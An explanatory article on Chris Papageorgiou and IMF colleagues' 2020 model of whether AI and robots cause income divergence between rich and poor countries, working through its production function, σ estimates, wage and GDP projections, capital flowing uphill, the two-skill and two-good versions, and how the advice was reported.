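# Chris Papageorgiou's findings on AI, wages and investment in developing economies

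## The question and the model, 2018 to 2020

Chris Papageorgiou is an economist in the research department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy. His main findings on artificial intelligence and developing countries come from a paper he wrote with four IMF colleagues: Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg, Siddharth Kothari and Sidra Rehman. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, asked what happens to output, wages and investment in poor countries when machines become much better at doing workers' jobs. They concluded that rich countries would probably gain more than poor ones, so that the ratio between rich-country and poor-country income per person would widen. Economists call such a widening divergence, and its opposite convergence. Papageorgiou already knew the subject well: RePEc's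 *Chris Papageorgiou* page lists a 2020 survey with Paul Johnson, *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?*

The conclusions are the five authors' own. The IMF issues working papers to invite comments, with a notice that the views are not necessarily those of the Fund, its board or its management. Abdychev, Alonso and colleagues (2018) used an early version of the model in *The Future of Work in Sub-Saharan Africa* to think about African jobs. Of the five, Alonso, Kothari and Rehman worked on that report, but Papageorgiou and Berg did not. The working paper followed on 11 September 2020, with funding from Britain's Department for International Development, and the *Journal of Monetary Economics* published Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022) under the same title.

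### A question about poor countries

By 2020 economists had written a lot about automation, but nearly all of it was about rich countries. Alonso and colleagues noted that *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a large collection from 2019, had no chapter on the international side of the subject. Optimists hoped that mobile phones and cloud computing would let poor countries skip expensive stages of development. Pessimists thought robots would stop poor countries from growing rich the way several Asian countries had, by starting with low-wage factory work. Most of this writing about developing countries was descriptive, and without a model it is hard to tell which assumption leads to which outcome.

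Machines that replace labour could threaten poor countries, because cheap labour is one of the main things they have to offer. But cheap labour also gives firms in these countries little reason to buy the machines, which might protect workers or might mean that the countries miss most of the gains.

Papageorgiou and his coauthors took their method from a model of a single rich economy in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018). Berg, Buffie and Zanna objected to the usual way of modelling new technology, in which progress makes some input more productive and raises real pay for every group of workers, though more for some than others. They treated robots as a separate kind of capital. In their model, robots compete with workers, while traditional capital (buildings, ordinary equipment) makes both workers and robots more productive.

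In the model, when robots improve, firms buy more of them, which increases the total supply of labour, human and mechanical, and pushes wages down. But a warehouse is worth more when it has robots to stock its shelves, so firms eventually invest more in warehouses and other traditional capital, which raises the demand for workers again. In one scenario, wages took twenty years to return to their starting level. In runs where robots were very close substitutes for people, the feedback between robots and traditional capital accounted for 84 to 94 percent of the rise in GDP.

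That model did not include poor countries. Berg, Buffie and Zanna, who built it, had remarked in *Robots, Growth, and Inequality* (2016), an article for general readers, that relative wages in developing economies could fall if the workers whom robots replace resemble the workforce there. The 2020 paper explored this possibility by adding a second country.

### Two countries and three inputs

Both countries in the basic model make the same good from labour, traditional capital and robots. "Robots" covers AI, machine learning, data networks and robotics, so it includes software that reads invoices as well as mechanical arms. The two countries have workforces of the same size, equally patient households, and firms that can buy the same robots.

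The countries differ in one number, total factor productivity (TFP): how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. It stands for institutions, know-how and everything else the model does not count as an input. Higher TFP makes a worker more valuable to a firm, so the rich country has higher wages. (A later version of the model adds a difference in skills.)

Workers cannot migrate, but in the main version of the model savings can move between countries, so a household in the poor country can finance a robot in the rich one and collect the return. Wages are fully flexible, so if firms want fewer workers, pay falls until everyone has a job. The model therefore does not account for unemployment.

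The production function is easiest to read in two layers. The inner layer combines workers and robots into a total that one can call labour services, V:

V = [ e^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) · (b·Z)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The outer layer combines labour services with traditional capital to give output, Y:

Y = A · K^α · V^(1−α)

The symbols mean the following:

- L is the number of workers, Z the stock of robots and K the stock of traditional capital.
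- A is TFP, the only term in the formula whose value the authors allow to differ between the countries by assumption.
- b is the productivity of a robot. The "robot revolution" is a doubling of b in both countries.
- α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of traditional capital.
- e sets how much weight workers have, relative to robots, in producing labour services.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between workers and robots.

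Most of what follows depends on σ, which measures how strongly firms respond to costs. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of a robot, firms raise the number of robots per worker by σ percent. At σ = 1, the extra robots exactly offset the change in relative costs, so robots and workers keep constant shares of income. (The formula above breaks down at 1, where economists replace it with its limit, the Cobb-Douglas function.) At σ = 3, robots take a larger share of income wherever wages are high. When σ is infinite, robots and workers are interchangeable, and Berg and colleagues found that wages then fall and never recover.

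The 2020 paper also changes the outer layer of the model it builds on. Berg and colleagues found that better robots lower wages immediately, before capital stocks adjust, when σ is larger than the elasticity between traditional capital and labour services divided by traditional capital's share of income. With their numbers, the threshold is 0.5/0.35, or about 1.4. Alonso and colleagues used the simpler Cobb-Douglas form for the outer layer, which fixes that elasticity at 1 and raises the threshold to 1/0.35, or about 2.9, almost at the top of the range they tried. For a given σ, their version is therefore more favourable to wages at first, at least until capital starts to move between countries.

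They made two other simplifications. They replaced the parent model's capitalists, who save, and workers, who spend all they earn, with a single household in each country that owns everything and also does the work. The only evidence about inequality within a country is therefore the division of income between labour and capital. They also dropped the parent model's costs of building up capital quickly, so investment in the two-country model can respond very fast.

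### The numbers behind the starting point

Several of the model's settings are conventional. Traditional capital receives 35 percent of income, both kinds of capital wear out at 5 percent a year, and households are patient enough that the long-run return on savings is around 4 percent.

Two targets then set the model's starting position. GDP per person in the rich country is 15 times that in the poor one, the ratio between the United States and low-income countries, and robots earn 4 percent of the rich country's national income. Berg and colleagues had chosen 4 percent because it makes robots about a tenth of the capital stock, close to the 10.1 percent that the economist William Nordhaus had reported for information capital in the United States. The figure therefore describes computers and software more than factory machinery.

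The authors tried values of σ from 1 to 3, and for each value they recalculated e and the poor country's TFP so that the model still matched both targets. The poor country's TFP was roughly 0.19 times the rich country's. This fivefold gap in productivity produces a fifteenfold gap in income because the more productive country also accumulates far more capital per worker.

By starting at σ = 1, the 2020 paper left out the cases in which poor countries catch up. Abdychev and colleagues had also looked at σ = 0.8, where robots mainly help workers do their jobs, as when an app tells a farmer how to treat an infested crop. In that case, the poor country gained more than the rich one because robots were most profitable where firms could combine them with cheap labour. The IMF used the same two-region design in its 2018 outlook for sub-Saharan Africa, and Brookings concluded from it in a *Figure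 of the week* that the outcome could go either way. The 2020 paper's choice of range is an assumption, which is defensible if one thinks AI mostly replaces workers.

### Robots per worker

A firm that wants to keep its costs down adds robots until the last dollar it spends on them yields as much output as the last dollar it spends on wages. Applied to the production function, that rule gives

Z/L = ((1−e)/e) · b^(σ−1) · (w/r)^σ

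where w is the wage and r the yearly cost of using a robot. Now divide the rich country's version of this equation by the poor country's. The terms e and b are the same in both and cancel. So does r: savers will not accept a lower return in one country than in the other, and even without any movement of savings, equally patient households would bring the two returns together in the long run. Only wages are left:

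(robots per worker, rich) / (robots per worker, poor) = (wage, rich / wage, poor)^σ

This example uses a wage ratio of 14. The ratio is slightly below the income ratio of 15 because, when σ is well above 1, workers receive about 61 percent of income in the rich country and almost 65 percent in the poor one. At σ = 1 the two shares are equal and the wage ratio is 15, but holding it at 14 makes the comparison easier to follow. The last column comes from the same equation, starting from the rich country's 4 percent.

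| σ | Robots per worker, rich country relative to poor | Robot share of income in the poor country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 4 percent |
| 2 | 196 | 0.3 percent |
| 3 | 2,744 | 0.02 percent |

The middle row agrees with the earlier version of the model, for which Abdychev and colleagues reported almost 200 times as many robots per worker in the rich region when robots substitute for labour. In the bottom row, a 14 to 1 difference in wages leads to a difference in robot use of about 2,700 to 1, and the poor economy has almost no robots. No barrier keeps robots out, but they cost the same in both places while workers are cheaper in the poor country, so firms there hire people.

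When robots become twice as productive, a country where 4 percent of income goes to robots gains much more than one where only 0.02 percent does, and this can cause the two to diverge. If σ = 1, they gain equally. Divergence therefore requires σ to be above 1, and its size depends on how far above.

### What the data can say about σ

Alonso and colleagues compared countries to get a rough idea of σ, and acknowledged that this was not a rigorous estimate. If the relation above holds in the real world, plotting the logarithm of robots per worker against the logarithm of wages should give a line whose slope is σ.

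They took counts of industrial robots in manufacturing from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that surveys robot use each year. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with higher wages had many more robots per worker, with a slope of about 1.65. Taken at face value, that slope would give the rich country in the model roughly 80 times as many robots per worker as the poor one.

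They also tested whether robot density had grown more where wages had grown more. The slope was about 3, but only after they dropped Iran, Argentina and Greece, where real wages had fallen sharply amid sanctions or economic crisis. With those countries included, it was barely above 1. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, since a wage collapse during a crisis is weak evidence of how firms choose between workers and machines in normal times. Still, the estimate implies strong divergence without these three countries and hardly any with them. They concluded that σ "may lie somewhere between 1.5 and 3", a range that fits the first slope and, with the three countries excluded, the second.

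Neither slope isolates σ, even for factory robots. High wages lead firms to automate, but automation can also make workers more productive and raise their wages. Some third factor, such as a country's mix of industries, could raise both wages and automation. The relation also describes economies that have finished adjusting, and in 2010 many had not. Middle-income countries held about 5 percent of the world's stock of industrial robots that year and almost 24 percent in 2016, largely because of China.

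The wage figures are also uneven. For most countries they measure hourly labour costs in manufacturing, but for 11, most of them developing economies, they are monthly pay figures from a different source, and only two of those series clearly cover manufacturing alone. The federation did not report the United States, Canada and Mexico separately until 2011, so the authors divided the 2010 total using the 2011 proportions. These problems need not bias the slope much, but the data behind it are weakest for poor countries, where evidence for the model matters most. The chart of robot density by income group has no low-income group, although the poor country in the model is a low-income one.

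Some outside evidence supports this. Eden and Gaggl, in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (2018), used American data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and information technology at 2.5 in the late 1990s, rising to 3.3. Berg and colleagues adapted those data to their own production function and got 2.13. They knew of no direct statistical estimate and did not want to rely on a few calculations from historical data, so they ran their model with values from 2.5 up to infinity. The 2.13 figure also comes from a setting in which machines replace only routine or unskilled workers, whereas in the basic two-country model they compete with all workers.

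The larger difficulty is that factory robots are not AI. The authors used industrial robots because comparable counts exist for many countries, and they stated explicitly that the technology they had in mind reaches well beyond manufacturing. A welding arm replaces a narrow set of physical tasks and needs a factory. Software that drafts letters or answers customers does not need a factory, and it could replace people much more or much less easily than robots do. The two main empirical inputs also cover different machines. The 4 percent robot share is based on information capital, while the slopes are based on industrial robots, which, as Berg and colleagues noted, the statistics on information technology exclude.

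## The 2020 projections for GDP, wages and investment

Alonso and colleagues doubled the productivity of robots in their model and held everything else fixed, including TFP and the size of the workforce. The results are conditional on these assumptions, and Alonso and colleagues did not estimate how likely a doubling is. Year 20 in the model is twenty years after robots start to improve, whenever that happens, not a calendar date.

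### GDP and wages in the long run

In the basic model, with one kind of worker, GDP and wages eventually rise in both countries at every value of σ tested. The gains are equal at σ = 1 and diverge at higher values. At σ = 3, the rich country's GDP ends up about 39 percent higher. Abdychev and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 for robots that replace workers, with wages rising in both regions but by more in the rich one.

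The paper's equations also show how much the poor country gains and how much wages change. Apart from the 39 percent, the long-run numbers that follow are reconstructed from those equations and the paper's starting values.

Once the economy has settled, the return on savings goes back to about 4 percent. A year's use of a robot or a building then costs roughly 9 percent of its price (the return plus wear and tear), as it did before. TFP has not changed, and competition keeps the price of the good equal to the cost of making it, so a unit of labour services, the combination of human and robot work, must also cost the same as before. Because robot work now costs half as much, wages must rise to keep that total unchanged. How far they rise depends on how much of the work robots were doing at the start.

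Call the robots' part of what firms spend on labour services s. In the rich country robots earn 4 percent of national income and labour services as a whole earn 65 percent, so s is 4/65, or 6.15 percent. In the poor country at σ = 3 it is about 0.03 percent. Writing the new values with a prime, the equations for σ above 1 reduce to three lines:

s′ = 2^(σ−1) · s

w′/w = [(1−s)/(1−s′)]^(1/(σ−1))

Y′/Y = (w′/w) · (1−s)/(1−s′)

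The first line gives robots' new share of spending on labour services, the second the rise in wages, and the third the rise in GDP. GDP rises faster than wages because workers' share of it falls.

At σ = 3, the robots' part rises fourfold in both countries. In the rich country it goes from 6.15 to 24.6 percent, which raises wages by 11.6 percent and GDP by 38.9 percent, in line with the published figure. In the poor country it goes from 0.03 to 0.13 percent, and the same formulas give a wage rise of 0.05 percent and a GDP rise of 0.15 percent. The poor country is hardly any richer with four times as many robots because it had so few to begin with.

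| σ | GDP, rich country | GDP, poor country | Wages, rich country | Wages, poor country | Rich-to-poor GDP ratio afterwards (15 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.7% | +4.7% | +4.7% | +4.7% | 15.0 |
| 1.5 | +8.6% | +2.2% | +5.7% | +1.5% | 15.9 |
| 2 | +14.5% | +0.9% | +7.0% | +0.5% | 17.0 |
| 3 | +38.9% | +0.15% | +11.6% | +0.05% | 20.8 |

The ratio of rich-country to poor-country wages also widens at σ = 3, from about 14 to 15.7. It changes much less than the GDP ratio because most of the rich country's extra income goes to the owners of capital. Robots' share of the rich country's national income rises from 4 to 16 percent, and the labour share falls from 61 to 49 percent. The labour share in the poor country stays at about 65 percent, so by this measure inequality rises more in the rich country.

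The table also shows how much the main result depends on σ. At 1.5, the bottom of the paper's suggested range, the GDP ratio rises from 15 to about 16, a change that would be hard to distinguish from other influences on growth over several decades. Using the cross-country slope of 1.65 as σ would give 16.2. The ratio rises enough to count as the "great divergence" of the title only when σ is near the top of the range.

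Very little of the rich country's gain comes directly from the better machines. If its stock of robots and traditional capital stayed the same, doubling robot productivity would raise GDP by only about 3.5 percent at σ = 3. The rest comes from investment, which has to be funded by saving. The country ends up with 5.6 times as many robots and 39 percent more traditional capital.

Because investment amplifies the initial gain, the 39 percent is sensitive to the other starting values as well. If robots had initially earned 2 percent of the rich country's income instead of 4, the same calculation would give a GDP gain of 16 percent, and with 8 percent it would give 127 percent. The poor country would gain less than half a percent in either case. If robots became three times as productive instead of twice, the rich country's GDP would roughly triple. A little beyond a fourfold improvement, its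 economy would have no steady state, because robots and traditional capital would be productive enough to finance their own expansion without more workers, and GDP would keep growing. The poor country would reach that point only after a 55-fold improvement. The direction of the result is therefore much more secure than its size, if σ is above 1.

Shohei Momoda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different model, according to a summary of their 2024 working paper by ITIF (2025), an American technology policy think tank. They modelled automation in an open economy and found that countries with a comparative advantage in robots over labour grow faster when they adopt robots, and then accumulate still more of them. The result comes from theory, not data, but it suggests that the advantage of starting with many robots does not depend on one particular model.

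### The years in between

For the transition, Papageorgiou and his coauthors let robot productivity double in equal steps over four years and then stay constant. They looked for a path of interest rates at which one country's lending matches the other's borrowing in every year. Households know the whole path from the start, so they begin to adjust their saving at once.

At σ = 3 the poor country's GDP falls for a time in absolute terms, not only relative to the rich country's, because savings move abroad. Better robots make investment very profitable in the rich country, raising demand there for many more robots and for the buildings and equipment used with them. Households in the rich country cannot supply all the money immediately, so the return on savings rises everywhere. Savers in the poor country lend abroad, and firms there no longer replace all of their traditional capital as it wears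 out. The stock of traditional capital shrinks for an extended period, even though the country's small number of robots is growing. Papageorgiou and his co-authors call this capital flowing "uphill", from the country where capital is scarce to the one where it is plentiful.

Alonso, Kothari and Rehman (2020) gave the same account for general readers in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*, a post on the IMF's blog that Papageorgiou did not co-author. They wrote that investment "gets diverted from developing countries" to pay for the build-up in advanced ones. Alonso and colleagues kept the fall in GDP among the main results in the abstract of the 2022 journal version.

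Suppose robots have finished doubling in productivity, σ is 3, and the return on savings is temporarily 5 percent instead of 4. Firms in the poor country will only keep traditional capital that earns the higher return, and according to the paper's equations that means about 15 percent less of it than at the start. GDP and wages there would each be about 5 percent lower. This example is not one of the paper's projections, but it shows that a one-percentage-point increase in the cost of capital can easily outweigh a long-run gain of 0.15 percent.

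When σ is 3, wages fall in both countries at first as firms replace workers with robots. They fall further in the poor country and take longer to recover, although robots are much rarer there. The example helps explain why. With the return at 5 percent, rich-country wages would already be about 1 percent above their starting level, because the new robots and buildings raise output per worker enough to offset the higher cost of capital. Workers in the poor country face the same rise in the cost of capital but get almost none of this benefit. Their pay falls mostly because traditional capital is scarce, as the tools and buildings that made them productive wear out while the money to replace them goes abroad.

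The speed of these changes is less certain. Without adjustment costs, money can leave the poor country as soon as returns diverge. But factories take time to build and can't quickly be turned back into cash, so with realistic delays GDP would probably fall more gradually. The projected fall is also for σ = 3, the highest value tested. At σ = 1, the two countries respond identically and neither has a reason to lend to the other, so money no longer drains from the poor country.

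### Consumption and foreign assets

Households in both countries consume less in the first few years because they save more to take advantage of high returns. The cut is deeper and lasts longer in the poor country, where households build up claims on the rich country's capital. In the new steady state, interest on those claims lets them consume more than their country produces.

This result implies a very large stock of wealth. In the model, the poor country initially consumes about 81 percent of its GDP and spends the other 19 percent replacing worn-out capital. To consume more than 100 percent while replacing that capital, it needs interest from abroad worth over 19 percent of GDP. At a return of about 4 percent, that requires net foreign assets of more than four and a half times annual GDP.

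It also means that consumption and GDP change by quite different amounts. In the poorer country, consumption rises from 81 percent of GDP to over 100 percent, an increase of at least 24 percent, while GDP grows by 0.15 percent. The rich country can raise its consumption by no more than about 26 percent after paying the interest. Living standards measured by consumption therefore improve by similar proportions, even as the GDP ratio goes from 15 to 21. Alonso and colleagues noted that the countries diverge less in consumption than in GDP, and they regarded the new technology as raising welfare in both over the household's whole lifetime, including the lean years.

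Real households in a low-income country might not save on this scale. They do so in the model because they are exactly as patient as rich households, know future returns in advance, and can lend abroad as safely and cheaply as anyone else. They also start with no foreign debt. A country that began as a borrower would have to pay the higher interest rate on its debts before it could earn anything from it. Many poor countries also depend on capital from abroad. Abdychev and colleagues reported that net private capital flows to sub-Saharan Africa had grown from $4 billion in the 1980s and 1990s to almost $60 billion in 2017. In such countries, the same mechanism might keep foreign investors away rather than send local savings abroad. The effect on domestic investment would be similar, but no one in the poor country would earn interest from lending abroad.

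### Open and closed capital accounts

The authors also ran the σ = 3 case with a closed capital account, so that each country had to finance its own investment. Closing the account does not change GDP or wages in the long run, because the return on capital settles at about 4 percent either way. It does affect the transition and who owns the capital at the end.

With the account closed, the robot revolution has little effect on the poor country. Its firms want few extra robots, its interest rate barely moves, and it avoids most of the fall in GDP and wages. The closure changes little for the rich country, whose interest rate jumps only slightly higher than when it can borrow abroad, because the poor economy is too small to finance much of the boom. An open account can hurt the poor country so much because a flow of savings that is minor for the rich country is very large relative to the poor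 country's economy.

With this protection, the poor country would give up nearly all of its long-run gain in consumption. By the same reconstruction, its consumption would rise by about 0.1 percent with a closed account, compared with at least 24 percent with an open one. If a single household owned everything and did all the work, as in the model, it would be better off accepting some bad years in return for the foreign assets.

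Real countries are not like that, and the model does not specify who in the poor country would own the assets. Ownership seems to matter because, in the model, workers' pay stays close to 65 percent of what the poor country produces but falls to roughly 54 percent of its total income once interest from abroad is included. Alonso and colleagues took this as a sign that inequality might rise in the developing country too.

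If a few wealthy families own the savings, they collect the interest while everyone else depends on wages. A worker with no savings would go through the years of lower pay and end up with a wage 0.05 percent higher than at the start. A closed capital account would be better for that worker because it avoids most of the fall in wages and leads to the same final wage, but the owners of the savings would prefer an open one. The poor country could in principle tax the income from foreign assets and share it out, but the model has no government, and wealth held abroad is often hard to tax.

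## Skills, trade and the advice to poorer countries, 2020 to 2022

In the basic model all workers are alike, so robots compete equally with surgeons and packers. Alonso and colleagues also ran versions in which robots replace only unskilled workers and make skilled ones more productive. When they then had the two countries trade different goods, they got their most pessimistic result, in which the poor country's GDP falls and never recovers.

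### Robots that replace only unskilled workers

"Skilled" here means educated beyond secondary school. By that measure 30 percent of workers are skilled in the rich country, as in the United States, and 2 percent in the poor one, as in low-income countries. Unskilled workers and robots still combine into labour services, V, by the same formula as before, but skilled workers, S, now enter production separately:

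Y = A · K^0.35 · S^0.30 · V^0.35

The exponents are shares of income. Traditional capital receives 35 percent, skilled workers receive 30 percent, and unskilled workers and robots share the remaining 35 percent. In the rich country, robots receive 4 percentage points of that shared portion. Because education now explains part of the income gap, the poor country's TFP can be about 0.38 times the rich country's, instead of 0.19.

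At σ = 3, the rich country's long-run gain from a doubling of robot productivity drops from about 39 percent to about 23 percent. In the basic model, firms could keep adding robots and buildings without running short of anything else. Here the number of skilled workers is fixed, so each round of investment bids up their pay and makes the next round less profitable. The authors also mentioned the narrower TFP gap, but in their equations the poor country's TFP doesn't affect the rich country's long-run gain, so it can't explain the drop.

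The long-run changes below also come from the paper's equations and starting values. The reconstructed GDP gain for the rich country at σ = 3 is within half a percentage point of the published 23 percent. Skilled pay rises by the same percentage as GDP because skilled workers' share of GDP stays at 30 percent.

| σ | GDP and skilled pay, rich country | GDP and skilled pay, poor country | Unskilled pay, rich country | Unskilled pay, poor country |
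|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.7% | +4.7% | +4.7% | +4.7% |
| 1.5 | +8.2% | +1.9% | +3.0% | +0.7% |
| 2 | +12.6% | +0.7% | +0.8% | +0.05% |
| 3 | +23.5% | +0.1% | −4.9% | −0.02% |

Unskilled workers lose more in the rich country because firms buy the robots there. The ratio of skilled to unskilled pay in that country rises from about 2.3 to about 2.9. In the poor country, pay hardly changes.

In the basic model, wages always ended up higher, however far they fell on the way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz gave the general reason why a second kind of worker changes this. They pointed out that people normally invest until the return on capital is back where it started. If labour is the only input whose supply can't grow, workers end up with the gain. But if another input is also fixed,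 such as skilled labour or land, its owners can take more than the whole gain, leaving unskilled workers permanently worse off.

In the two-skill model this happens when σ is above about 2.2, which is the share of income that does not go to traditional capital (0.65) divided by the share that goes to skilled workers (0.30). The most relevant estimate available, Berg, Buffie and Zanna's for information technology and unskilled labour, was 2.13. This was too close to the threshold to settle whether unskilled workers in rich countries would gain or lose.

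### A second good

The last version of the model has two unnamed goods, which can be thought of as machinery and clothing. Skilled workers account for 35 percent of the cost of machinery and 25 percent of the cost of clothing, traditional capital for 35 percent of both, and unskilled workers and robots for the rest. With these settings, the rich country makes both goods, while the poor country makes only clothing because it would make machinery at a loss.

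Suppose robots become twice as productive and σ is high. The effects then run as follows:

1. Firms buy more robots, mostly in the rich country, and need fewer unskilled workers. Unskilled wages fall.
2. Clothing uses more unskilled labour and robots than machinery does, so it becomes cheaper relative to machinery. For the poor country, which sells clothing and buys machinery, the terms of trade get worse.
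3. Firms build their robots and traditional capital out of machinery. A clothing firm in the poor country must now sell more shirts to pay for each new machine, so it invests less.
4. With less capital, the poor country makes less clothing. It makes nothing else, so its GDP falls, and it stays lower because the change in prices is permanent.

Clothing firms in the rich country face the same drop in price, but they use so many robots that they expand anyway. Some clothing production in effect moves back to the rich country, a shift the authors compared to "re-shoring".

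According to the paper's equations, a 1 percent fall in the price of clothing eventually cuts the poor country's output by about half a percent. At σ = 3, better robots alone would raise that output by only about 0.1 percent, so a price fall of 0.2 percent is enough to cancel the gain. At low values of σ, the poor country uses more robots and benefits more from them directly, and its GDP can rise despite the lower price.

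This result is more serious than the fall in GDP in the basic model, which was temporary and accompanied by interest income from foreign assets. Alonso and colleagues kept it in the abstract of the 2022 journal version, writing that GDP "may decline permanently". They checked that the result holds even if investment goods are made only partly from machinery, since clothing still becomes cheaper relative to those goods.

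But the result depends on which workers the robots replace. In a footnote, the authors wrote that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the effect on the terms of trade would reverse. Clothing would become more expensive relative to machinery, and the poor country could buy more with what it sells. Many people in 2020 assumed that machines would replace unskilled workers, a view the authors called "plausible and widespread". The model assumes this too, so its results aren't evidence for it.

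Korinek and Stiglitz cited the 2020 paper as a quantitative evaluation of such losses, and they reached a similar conclusion from a simpler model without robots. In that model, a poor country has only unskilled labour to sell, and a new technique lets producers in rich countries use more capital and less labour. Unless the world has so much capital that the technique raises output enormously, the poor country's income falls outright, at least until people have had time to invest more. In their example, a country exports textiles and imports food, and a fall in textile prices could push some people who already live near subsistence below it. Both results are theoretical, and their authors had discussed their work at the same IMF conference, so the agreement adds less than an independent test with data would.

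### What the authors left out

Alonso and colleagues listed several things that their model ignores. Some would probably help poor countries:

- **Leapfrogging.** New technology may let a country skip expensive stages of development, as optimists hoped, and sell services abroad sooner. Both would narrow the gap.
- **Migration.** The authors expected that letting unskilled workers move to the rich country would reduce divergence.

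The model leaves out learning by doing, the experience that lets a country move from simple factory work to harder products. Losing clothing production therefore does no harm in the model beyond the lost income. If factory work does build that experience, re-shoring would harm the poor country much more than the model predicts.

Research in rich countries may produce discoveries that spread and raise productivity elsewhere. But firms that pay high wages have the most reason to invent machines that save unskilled labour, the kind that hurts poor countries in the model.

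The model also assumes perfect competition, so no firm can charge more than its costs. The authors said only that market power could affect how countries share the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz were more definite, arguing that AI tends to produce a few dominant firms, located in a few powerful countries, that serve the whole world. Profits from customers in poor countries would then flow to the owners of those firms, widening the gap.

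Korinek and Stiglitz added a risk that the IMF model cannot represent because its inputs do not include natural resources. AI may help firms use less oil or metal, which would be good for the climate but would lower the income of countries that depend on exporting them.

### The advice, and how well the model supports it

The authors wrote that there is "no silver bullet for averting divergence". They advised developing countries to raise productivity and skills "more urgently than ever before" so that machines complement workers instead of replacing them. They conceded that this is "easier said than done".

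Papageorgiou and his co-authors argued that higher total factor productivity (TFP) raises wages, which gives firms a reason to invest in robots and traditional capital, and that this investment adds to the original gain. They said that TFP gains are always beneficial but bring larger benefits during a robot revolution.

The equations bear this out, but the extra gain goes almost entirely to rich countries. Take the basic model at σ = 3 and raise a country's TFP by 10 percent:

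| Country | Long-run GDP gain with the old robots | Long-run GDP gain with robots twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 19.8% | 38.2% |
| Poor | 15.8% | 15.9% |

In the model, the poor country has good reason to raise TFP because it gains a lot with either the old or the new robots. Better robots add little to that gain, since the country's wages are still too low for firms to want many of them. At σ = 1.5, they raise the gain from 16.2 to 16.4 percent. Even if the country doubled its TFP at σ = 3, its GDP would rise by 192 percent with the old robots and 195 percent with the new ones.

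A better case for urgency is that the rich country is pulling ahead. To keep the income ratio at 15 after the robot revolution, the poor country would need to raise its TFP by about 24 percent if σ = 3, or about 4 percent if σ = 1.5, with the rich country's TFP unchanged. A 24 percent rise would be a very large improvement for a country already held back by its institutions and know-how.

TFP is also a measurement, which governments cannot set directly. Reforming the courts or building a more reliable power grid may raise it, but the paper does not identify which reforms would do so, by how much or at what cost, and it does not simulate any programme.

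The advice on education has similar gaps. Training takes years of teachers' and students' time before it adds to output, and the two-skill model leaves this out. In the model, 2 percent of the poor country's workforce receives 30 percent of the income, so a skilled worker there earns about 42 times as much as an unskilled one, and exactly as much as a skilled worker in the rich country. That is hard to believe of a real low-income country. With skilled workers this valuable, raising their share of the workforce from 2 to 3 percent would raise the poor country's GDP by about 20 percent, whether or not robots improved.

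Alonso and colleagues cited a 2019 article in which Eden and Gaggl argued that developing countries use less information technology partly because they have fewer of the skilled workers who complement it. This is a separate reason to think that skills matter for using new technology. It supports the advice to expand education but does not establish how much education would be enough.

### Why not share the gains?

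In principle, the winners from better robots could compensate the losers and still be better off. A government can attempt this within one country through taxes and transfers, but the authors considered it "much less plausible" on a large scale between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz gave two reasons: no world government exists to organise the payments, and national governments care mainly about their own citizens. In another IMF working paper, *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (2021), Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz described existing transfers across borders as "voluntary and limited".

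This leaves poor countries to rely on their own efforts unless the rules of the world economy change. Korinek and Stiglitz proposed rules that would let countries tax digital transactions within their borders, and suggested a global minimum tax on capital, which might encourage inventions that use more labour. They also called for stronger competition policy against the largest technology firms and for intellectual property rules better suited to poor countries. Within poor countries, they recommended spending on education and infrastructure, partly because such projects employ many people while they are under way. They also thought governments could steer new technology towards uses in farming and services that raise the demand for workers.

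These proposals deal with problems that the 2020 paper mentioned only briefly, such as market power and the direction of research. But Korinek and Stiglitz did not show that the proposals would be enough to prevent divergence, and most need the agreement of the countries that stand to gain from the present rules.

### The warning about Africa

Alonso and colleagues expected Africa to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force by 2030. Policymakers had hoped that factory jobs would move there as wages rose in China. Alonso and colleagues ended by warning that "robots may steal these jobs from Africa", and that without rapid progress in productivity and education, the continent's growing workforce could become a burden instead of an advantage.

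The warning goes beyond what the model supports. The model assumes a fixed workforce and no unemployment, so it can't show what happens when millions of young people start looking for work. The two-good version comes closest to supporting it, because better robots in that version move some low-skill production to the rich country. Whether that would stop an African country from industrialising depends largely on learning by doing, which the model omits.

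### The blog post and its readers

Most readers encountered the advice through the IMF blog post of 2 December 2020. It was signed by Cristian Alonso of the Fiscal Affairs Department, Siddharth Kothari of the Asia and Pacific Department and Sidra Rehman of the Middle East and Central Asia Department, according to the Inter Press Service reprint (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen Gap Between Rich & Poor Nations*).

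In the post, Alonso and colleagues gave the paper's three causes of divergence and repeated its advice almost word for word. But they left out the list of factors missing from the model and the point that large transfers between countries are unlikely. They wrote that robots may "steal these jobs" without naming Africa, and they ended more hopefully than the paper, saying that developing countries could still benefit from their young populations if they improved productivity and education quickly.

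Others then republished the text with few changes, including the World Economic Forum, under the title *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* The journalist Carolyn Fortuna (2020) wrote about the research for the website CleanTechnica in *Artificial Intelligence Is An Amazing Disruptor*. She began with a rubbish truck in Florida whose robotic arm had replaced the workers who used to ride on the back. She repeated the advice about skills and productivity without asking what it would cost or whether it would work.

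In January 2023 the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution featured the paper in a post titled *National Average is Over*, which contained only the abstract and the authors' names. The post included the result that poor countries' GDP might fall permanently if robots replaced only unskilled workers, but left out the result that the effect on the terms of trade would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead.

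## Papageorgiou's revised view and the evidence, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2023 Papageorgiou was less sure that AI would widen the gap between countries. Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri (2023) wrote in *Technology's Bifurcated Bite*, a December article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, that generative AI had made AI's effect on different countries "uncertain". Andrew Berg had also worked on the 2020 paper, and Maryam Vaziri is an IMF economist.

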